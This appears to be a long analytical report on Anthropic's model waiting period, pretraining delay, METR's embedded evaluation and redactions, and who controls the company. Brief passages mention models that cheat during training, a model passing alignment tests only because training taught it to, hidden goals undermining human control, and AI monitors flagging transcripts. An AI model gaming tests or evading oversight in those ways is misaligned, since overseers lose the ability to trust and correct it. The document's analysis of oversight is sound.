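Amodei proposes that the law require a much longer wait than the one Anthropic has adopted. The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Every American developer would have to observe it for a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities".

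The table below is an illustration that uses invented cycle lengths of 60 and 180 days between one model and the next. It assumes that all capabilities research stops during the wait, which makes the waiting period look as effective as possible.

| Waiting period | 60-day cycle becomes | 180-day cycle becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 74 days, a 19% slower pace | 194 days, a 7% slower pace |
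| 60 days (low end of the proposal for law) | 120 days, a 50% slower pace | 240 days, a 25% slower pace |
| 90 days (high end of the proposal for law) | 150 days, a 60% slower pace | 270 days, a 33% slower pace |

If researchers instead get half as much done with the previous model as they would with the new one, a 14-day wait sets them back only seven days. The pace then falls by about 10% on the 60-day cycle and 4% on the 180-day cycle.

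A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If AI could someday produce a successor in five days, a 14-day wait with no research in between would stretch the cycle to 19 days, nearly four times as long. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control. The comparison fits a wait of 60 to 90 days better than one of 14 days, because a company could still produce about two dozen generations a year under the shorter wait.

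Two groups have estimated the effect with a more detailed model of AI progress. One is the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and built the model. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that if companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Those longer figures assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

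In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate when AI would reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new AI model, but it is still short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

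The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they do not confirm each other because they come from one model. Lifland also warns that the uncertainty is large. The general conclusion that a two-week wait gains weeks and a wait of two or three months gains months is more reliable than the exact numbers, since it follows from letting older models continue the research.

### What Anthropic delayed until January

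News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed, partly because Amodei announced several delays at once. The six-week delay is to pretraining of the next generation of models, which Anthropic had planned to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the models customers already use remain available.

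The Associated Press story describes the delay correctly. Johnson, at CyberScoop, applies the six weeks to the release of Anthropic's latest model, but passages quoted in the same article show that the paused releases are separate. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers those releases. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* distinguishes between the steps.

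| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Start of pretraining for the next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring; no end date given |

Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". It has not published the criteria it will use. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. The August pause in some reinforcement learning, by contrast, followed the break-ins.

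During the delay, more than 100 technical employees are moving from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They are a different group from the product engineers who moved in April. TechCrunch's report, which Slashdot quotes, lists some of the planned work:

- finding and fixing vulnerabilities
- setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models
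- cleaning up training environments and pretraining data
- replacing outside software with software built at Anthropic

Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei writes in a footnote that he expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one planned for November.

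Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay. Amodei's footnote is about Anthropic's schedule, so both could be right: Anthropic's next model could arrive a month late while the research that leads to dangerous AI loses only days.

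The transfer of staff might matter more than the six-week delay. Those employees are no longer working on frontier models, and if they stay in their new jobs after January, the slowdown will outlast the delay. Anthropic could also use the six weeks well even if they barely delay more dangerous systems. For example, a restricted computing cluster protects the next model for as long as the cluster exists.

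### Häggström's objection and Amodei's case

Häggström considers the waiting period almost worthless. If Claude goes through six more generations before Anthropic can no longer control it, and all research stops during each 14-day wait, the waits would delay a likely catastrophe by 84 days. Häggström suspects that six generations may be a gross overestimate, which would make the delay even shorter.

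The calculation gives a result more favorable to Anthropic than Gould and Bostock's detailed model does. Their model puts the delay at 37 days, less than half of the calculation's 84, mainly because it lets older models continue the research. Häggström's claim about the size of the delay is therefore well supported.

After Amodei's September essay, Häggström compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Häggström's advice in both cases is to stop the car. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do, and therefore rejects Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

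Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and accepts that it is far shorter than the one proposed for law. Even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a new model before it contributes to the next one. Amodei also hopes to influence other companies by example. Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tend to tell the companies they turned down, and according to Amodei, those companies then take more interest in the practice. A successful two-week experiment would be easier for a rival to copy than a long shutdown.

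Amodei calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Short delays also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

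Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the current path is. If Häggström is right that it probably ends in catastrophe, losing a commercial lead matters very little by comparison. Someone who shares Amodei's belief that careful developers can make the risk very small has more reason to keep a careful developer in the lead. The case for stopping also depends on what rivals would do, because the world might gain little time if Anthropic stopped and the others continued at the same speed. Häggström favors having a company stop and publicly explain why, in the hope of changing what the others do.

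Competition is a weaker argument against a wait of, say, 30 or 60 days at Anthropic alone. Because older models keep working, a 60-day wait would set the company back by much less than 60 days of progress on each model. The delays would still add up, and in a race measured in months they could be serious. But Anthropic has already accepted a six-week delay to pretraining, so it has some room to wait longer than 14 days.

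In September, Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting periods would not provide that much time. Even the 60-day version gives about four months, so the agency in Amodei's proposal would have to lengthen it considerably, or the law would have to slow development in other ways.

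Lifland's position is between the two. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because it thinks making the risk very small will take many years. It still considers the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice. The group has also suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

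The value of the practice depends on what Anthropic does with the two weeks. Some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or a model works on a long task. Anthropic could make the experiment more informative by publishing what it tested during each wait, what it found and whether it found anything important after day 14. Serious problems regularly turning up in the third or fourth week would be a strong argument for a longer wait.

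### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on Monday, November 30, the day Amodei published the essay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before and were up about 8% in early trading that Monday.

The rise is evidence that investors did not panic at the news of a delay, but poor evidence that they reward caution, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and was already volatile. Its previous close was $91.88, so it had recovered more than 10% from the low before the essay came out.

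The essay also gave investors several reasons to buy or sell. Delaying a model may delay revenue, but a federal law would slow Anthropic's competitors too, and some investors may have taken the precautions as a sign that the next model will be very powerful. One day's share price cannot separate these effects from each other or from unrelated news. Comparing it with other AI companies' share prices that day would help account for unrelated news, but would not show which part of the essay investors liked.

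## What can the outside evaluators see, and what can they publish?

Six people from METR now work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access to its systems as the company's own risk team has. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can redact some of the confidential information behind them. From the assessment METR published on November 5, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

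### From a promise to an arrangement

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how models are trained and how the finished models behave. This is broader than testing a model before its release. For example, an outside tester might discover that a model cheats, but an evaluator who works alongside staff would be more likely to learn that they had noticed the cheating two months earlier and kept training.

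On September 29, President Donald Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings.

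Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories did not define who counts as a qualified or independent evaluator. A company that let experts examine its systems for months would keep the pledge, but so would one that paid the consultants who designed its controls to check a short list of them. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the pledge does leave these terms undefined.

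The accord added little to Anthropic's obligations, because Amodei had already promised something more specific. Its main effect was to commit five other companies to a weaker version of the same promise.

### Three evaluators on different terms

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will test models and their safeguards, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

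Anthropic pays Accenture, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a finding that advanced models are unsafe could hurt its sales. When the announcement was made, no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and Anthropic said many of the details were still being worked out.

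SecureBio joined the list in the October 15 announcement. It specializes in biological threats, so its natural role is to examine whether Claude could help someone cause an outbreak, which general AI evaluators usually need specialists to assess.

METR has the broadest access of the three. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

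Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard better than Accenture because it takes no payment from Anthropic, though it does accept free use of Claude. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, and it can supply far more people than a small nonprofit.

Anthropic said in its October announcement that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

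Embedding evaluators adds security risk because each one increases the number of people with standing access to Anthropic's most sensitive systems, a number the company had cut in the spring. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

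No outside body has to approve changes to these arrangements. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access or stop using Accenture, and either evaluator can quit.

### Eleven weeks inside

METR's November 5 assessment of research speed is the best evidence so far of how embedded evaluation works in practice. It is an imperfect test of the October terms, because the work began on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced them. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time.

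Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa, but could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. One useful item was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. If staff start using a model in March and the company releases it in July, an outsider who goes by release dates will date the advance four months late, and will miss it entirely if the company never releases the model.

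Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question. Canceling a check is a greater loss than redacting a finding because no outsider learns the answer, whereas METR has seen the evidence behind a redacted finding and can take it into account.

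Anthropic dropped a planned check that might have shown how much computing power its safety work was getting. The result would have been useful by the end of November, when Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, because they also need computing power for their experiments. METR's terms left it free to disclose that Anthropic had dropped the check, which counts in their favor.

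METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It could freely publish its main finding, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

The terms had been stricter for the October 20 review of the misalignment section of the August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR changed some wording and improved its methods after feedback but did not change its conclusions.

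Anthropic removed nothing under the stricter October terms and a great deal under the later November ones, probably because the October reviewers had seen only a risk report, while the November team had seen training metrics and research data. Evaluators with deeper access will have more confidential information in their drafts, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how open a company is.

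### What Anthropic withheld

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. The same terms applied to METR's companion review of the August risk report.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Besides the forecasts, bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, according to Bot Mutiny. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. But it says it described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or in notes in the text.

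To take an invented example, suppose METR learned that Anthropic's algorithms had improved by 15% a quarter in 2025 and were now improving by 40% a quarter. Anthropic could remove both numbers, but METR could still write that research had sped up considerably, that it had seen estimates of algorithmic progress, and that its conclusion depended on them. Readers would know what kind of evidence existed, but not whether another analyst would have drawn the same conclusion from it.

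Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive. The explanation is plausible for much of what Anthropic withheld. A rival that knew what was slowing Anthropic's research could avoid the same bottleneck. Faster rivals are a commercial threat to Anthropic, which also describes them as a danger.

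However, a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same material and could give the same reason. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The missing forecasts are the most serious loss, because Anthropic's announcement to investors five days later depended on what it expected of future models.

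Anthropic could reduce the problem without helping its rivals much. It could let a second evaluator read the unredacted assessment and say publicly whether it agrees. It could also publish the withheld details after a year or so, when they would be less useful to competitors.

Redactions also slow the science of evaluation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot criticize or improve the methods. Cotra was giving a personal view, not METR's.

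EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important, in addition to access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis whose data Anthropic has removed.

Cotra's warning applies more to some of Anthropic's claims than to others. An evaluator with the right records could check whether Anthropic kept to its 14-day waiting period. An evaluator can't test a claim that catastrophic risk is "low" in the same way, and can only say whether the argument for it is convincing.

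### Gyges's case against METR

The most forceful critic of the arrangement is SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," raising objections about METR's independence, size and lack of authority. Gyges published the essay on September 16, a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor.

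Gyges points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that could be worth millions of dollars. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient, but that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof.

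The financial objection is the weaker part of the case for a conflict of interest. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If the $10 million is part of that, it is about a seventh of the total. METR used its free tokens in the November assessment mostly for data analysis, and Gyges does not suggest that METR would resell them.

The social ties are harder to dismiss. In November, METR disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. AI safety evaluators and the people who work on safety at AI companies come from the same small field, so some ties are unavoidable. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The review would cost little and would be useful whatever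 the firm found.

These ties do not seem to have made METR uncritical. It publicly faulted the February and August risk reports, and it released the original version of its May review alongside the updated one. But METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, and outsiders cannot know whether it has held back any criticism.

Gyges's objection about staffing depends on what METR is supposed to do. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of METR's staff directly evaluate models. That team was large enough to produce a useful estimate of research speed, but monitoring a whole company is a different task.

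For example, Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. If METR's staff read 300 of them at random and found nothing serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were serious. That would be useful to know, but there could still be as many as 1,000 serious transcripts, and just one might reveal a disaster in progress. Six people can therefore check whether a monitoring system is working, but they can't do its job themselves.

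Gyges presents METR's lack of authority as the least important objection, but the October terms address it least. METR cannot order Anthropic to fix a problem or stop a training run, and Anthropic can end METR's access. METR's only real power is to publish. If it found that Anthropic had broken the waiting period, it could say so publicly, and the company would have to explain itself to customers, investors and its own staff. That pressure might be enough to make Anthropic correct an embarrassing but minor breach, but it is less likely to work if obeying METR would mean Anthropic losing its position in the race.

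Anthropic does not claim that METR has any such authority. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic wrote that evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. METR has not claimed to be a regulator either. Years before this arrangement, it said its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that nobody should consider them audits.

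Much of Gyges's anger is about Amodei's comparison with banking, which Gyges calls a malicious lie. Amodei wrote only that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", and in the same essay called on governments to require other leading companies to do the same. The comparison is misleading about METR's current position but reasonably describes what Amodei wants the law to create.

### Auditors and bank supervisors

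In some ways, METR resembles both a financial auditor and a bank supervisor. An auditor checks a company's accounts. A bank supervisor is a government official who checks that a bank is sound and follows the rules, sometimes from an office inside the bank.

| | METR at Anthropic | Financial auditor | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Anthropic | The company | The government |
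| Who pays | METR's own funders; Anthropic provides free tokens | The company | A government agency, which may charge banks fees |
| What it checks against | Anthropic's own claims, using METR's methods | Established accounting standards | Banking law and regulations |
| Access | Close to an employee's, but Anthropic declined or dropped some work | Whatever the audit requires; a refusal can cost the company a clean opinion | Set by law |
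| What the public learns | METR's conclusions and the evidence Anthropic does not redact | A formal opinion, in a standard form | Little, because most findings are confidential |
| Power over the company | Publication | Can refuse to give a clean opinion | Can order changes and impose penalties |
| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw access | The company can change auditors but must have one | The bank cannot end it |

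METR takes no fee, so it avoids a conflict of interest that auditors face. Companies pay the auditors who judge their accounts, and securities law manages that conflict with detailed rules on independence. The public also learns more from METR than from a bank supervisor, who may find serious problems at a bank and never tell its customers.

The auditor has two advantages that METR lacks, the first of which is an agreed standard. Two auditors who examine the same accounts should reach similar conclusions because they apply the same rules. Two AI evaluators might use different methods and disagree about whether a risk is low, without either being clearly wrong. Doubts about AI evaluation are widespread. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports questions about both the state of the science and the independence of the field.

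The auditor's other advantage is that a listed company must have one. If the company dismisses an auditor who asks awkward questions, it has to hire another and disclose the change, and investors will want to know the reason. Anthropic could end METR's access and hire no replacement.

A bank supervisor who finds a bank taking dangerous risks can make it stop, even if the bank disagrees and its competitors are taking the same risks. Outside AI evaluators lack this power, and only a government could give it to them.

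Anthropic could bring METR closer to an auditor's position without waiting for a law. It could keep the power to remove its evaluators but promise to announce publicly, 90 days in advance, any decision to end or narrow METR's access, and to let METR publish its own account of the reasons.

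## Who inside Anthropic can enforce, change or drop the measures?

Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer make most of the decisions that METR can only comment on. The board of directors can overrule them, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. The seven co-founders control most other stockholder votes. Employees and public stockholders have much less power.

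### The executives and the safety officer

Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what it means for the company's plans. Version 2.2 of the safety policy, from 2025, made the officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions and deciding how the policy applied in unclear cases. Both know the technology well, but they also co-founded the company they are judging.

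Under version 2.2's procedure for changing the policy, the chief executive and the safety officer proposed a change, the board approved it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic published the new text before it took effect. If the February rewrite kept this procedure, only the board can refuse a change. The trust can object during the consultation but has no veto, and staff and the public see only the approved text.

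That procedure does not apply to the measures Amodei announced on November 30, because Anthropic never put them in the policy. Anthropic has not published a rule on who must agree before it ends the waiting period, resumes general releases or starts the delayed training run. It has not published one for METR's access either.

### The board and its safety committee

The board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), lists who held them in early October. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty.

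When Narasimhan joined in April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, another of those directors, resigned in May, which ended that majority and left three trust appointees and three others. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to a majority but did not use that right for at least four months.

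Narasimhan and Liddell are the members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. The committee is the natural choice for the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for. Both come from the trust's side of the board, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan also runs a company that has to prove its products safe before selling them. But neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on Anthropic's staff and on evaluators such as METR to tell them when something is wrong.

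Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. That committee also gets advance notice when the trust appoints a new trustee, so management learns of the appointment beforehand.

### The trust

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the five trustee positions was vacant in November. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

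After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support that view. Anthropic describes them as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. Stubbs comes closest to a technical background, and sits on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. Trustees with these backgrounds can tell whether a process is sound, but they would find it harder to judge arguments about a model's hidden goals, and Anthropic relies on such arguments in its risk reports.

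The trust's direct powers are narrow. The S-1 explicitly denies it authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), said the trust could block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed at the time. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it appoints, as the October charter suggests. The charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes this was meant to give the trust's directors time to prevent them.

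### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separated voting power from economic ownership when it went public. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of three directors.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
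| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Founder control is common among technology companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic is unusual in also putting most of the board outside the founders' control. But Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats on its own, the same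 number as the founders.

The co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. While all seven co-founders remain, any four who agree control the general vote. If the group shrinks to three, two could cast 50.1% of the vote. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

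Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could sell or give away 98% of those shares and still have the same say over Class F.

Once the founders' Class F stock is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, and only one group will be up for election at a time. A hostile buyer would therefore need at least two elections to replace most of the board. If someone not committed to Anthropic's mission ever came to hold the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

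### If the board wanted to end the waiting period

Suppose a rival releases a much stronger model in February, and some directors want Anthropic to drop its 14-day waiting period to catch up.

They need four votes out of seven. When every seat is filled, the trust has appointed all but three of the directors, so at least one trust appointee has to agree. If the trust has left a seat empty and the new charter has kept the old rule on ties, three directors and the chief executive's casting vote would be enough.

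Amodei could argue and vote against the decision. He could also refuse to carry it out, but a board can replace its chief executive.

The trustees have no vote on the question. They could remove the directors they had appointed and choose others who would restore the wait, a serious threat that might change how a director votes. But finding a new director takes weeks or months, as the vacancy in 2026 shows, and the wait lasts only two weeks. By the time a new majority voted, staff would already have used the new model for research on its successor.

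If the founders disagreed with the board, they could replace the three directors chosen by the general vote, but not the four appointed by the trust. If all four trust appointees wanted to end the wait, the founders' 50.1% would not be enough to stop them.

Public stockholders may have legal remedies, but they could not stop the decision by voting, because the founders outvote them. Employees have Class E votes, but neither Anthropic's nor Popular AI's description of these votes suggests that they cover research practices. Employees could still refuse to do the work or resign, which would put pressure on Anthropic because it competes hard for researchers.

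The proposal would more likely come from Amodei than from the board. He announced the waiting period in a personal essay and called it an experiment, and he could end it the same way, without a vote. The directors would then have to decide whether to step in. If Anthropic wrote the waiting period into its safety policy and the procedure from version 2.2 still applied, he would need the board's approval to change it, the trust would have to be consulted, and the public would see the change before it took effect.

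### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Whether he is right depends on what "overrule" means.

The founders and employees cannot reverse the trust's ordinary decisions. Only the Class T share carries the right to elect and remove the trust's directors, so the trustees' choice joins the board even if the founders and all the employees object, although one seat requires extra approval.

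Stockholders may be able to change or abolish the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and presented this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. According to loops, the pre-IPO charter contained no such override, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that any failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

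The founders would probably struggle to reach a supermajority alone, even though their Class A shares add to the 50.1%. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares before the IPO. Roughly a third of the stock belongs to Amazon, Google and the fund, and has no vote. The founders' combined 1.7 billion shares are therefore about 15% of the voting stock, which adds around seven points and gives them roughly 57% of the general vote. If changing the trust required two-thirds, a threshold used here only for illustration, they would need another ten points, or about a fifth of all Class A votes.

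Employees could supply the rest through the Class A stock that many of them own, or through Class E, which Popular AI describes as voting on "specified protections". If those protections include the trust's powers, the failsafe could now be a joint decision by founders and employees, and Mowshowitz would be right. This is the most natural explanation for giving employees a separate class of votes with no claim on profits.

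On that reading, Class E also protects the trust. Founders who wanted to weaken the trust would first have to persuade the staff, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its safety commitments. But employees, unlike the trustees, have a financial stake in the company. If the trust blocked a profitable release, employees would lose money, and they might be asked to vote on the trust's powers soon afterward.

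The possibility that the trust could be abolished may influence the trustees even if nobody proposes it. They can use their power freely in small disputes. But before blocking something that both founders and employees thought the company needed, they would have to consider whether the trust would survive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the IPO to put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

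### How staff can report a breach

An employee who believes Anthropic is breaking its safety policy can report it under the company's policy on noncompliance and retaliation. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The policy is written for employees and board members, but AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, thinks it also covers research partners and evaluation organizations, which would include METR. AIWI analyzed the policy when Anthropic first published it, and Anthropic revised the procedure in March 2026, so some details may have changed.

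Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also makes many of the decisions that someone might want to report. To address this, version 2.2 of the safety policy required a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. In the same version, Anthropic promised to protect anyone who made a report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

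The policy's larger limitation is that it covers only suspected violations of the safety policy, a point AIWI stresses. Anthropic handles other misconduct, including breaches of the law, under separate policies that were not public when AIWI wrote.

If Anthropic staff used a new model to improve its successor during the waiting period, the company would be breaking a public commitment. But an employee who noticed could not report it as a violation of the safety policy, because the policy does not mention the waiting period. The February rewrite had a similar effect on a wider scale, since removing firm rules from the policy left staff with fewer violations to report. Employees can still report that a risk report was late or that the company hid a redaction, but thinking the report's argument is bad gives them no violation to report, because the policy leaves that judgment to the chief executive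 and the safety officer.

### The pressure to keep up

All of these people work under strong commercial pressure, much of which Anthropic describes in the S-1. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", that is, using AI to build better AI.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of the failure it expects if its directors hold back AI-built AI and a rival does not. The warning is a poor guide to what the company intends, because the lawyers who write a prospectus try to mention everything that could go wrong. Amodei later opposed removing people altogether from building AI, so Anthropic can follow both statements only by automating most of that work while people keep control.

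The company's contracts add to the pressure. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, comes due in the twelve months after September 30. Annualized third-quarter revenue was slightly less than that. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for capacity it has already ordered, and it grows by releasing new models.

Anthropic nevertheless has enough cash to withstand short delays. The IPO and a private sale held alongside it brought in about $117 billion after expenses, and Mowshowitz puts the cash on hand before that at $131 billion. Six weeks without a new training run will not threaten the company, but a two-year pause might, because its commitments come to roughly $900 billion over the longer term and its cash covers only about a quarter of that.

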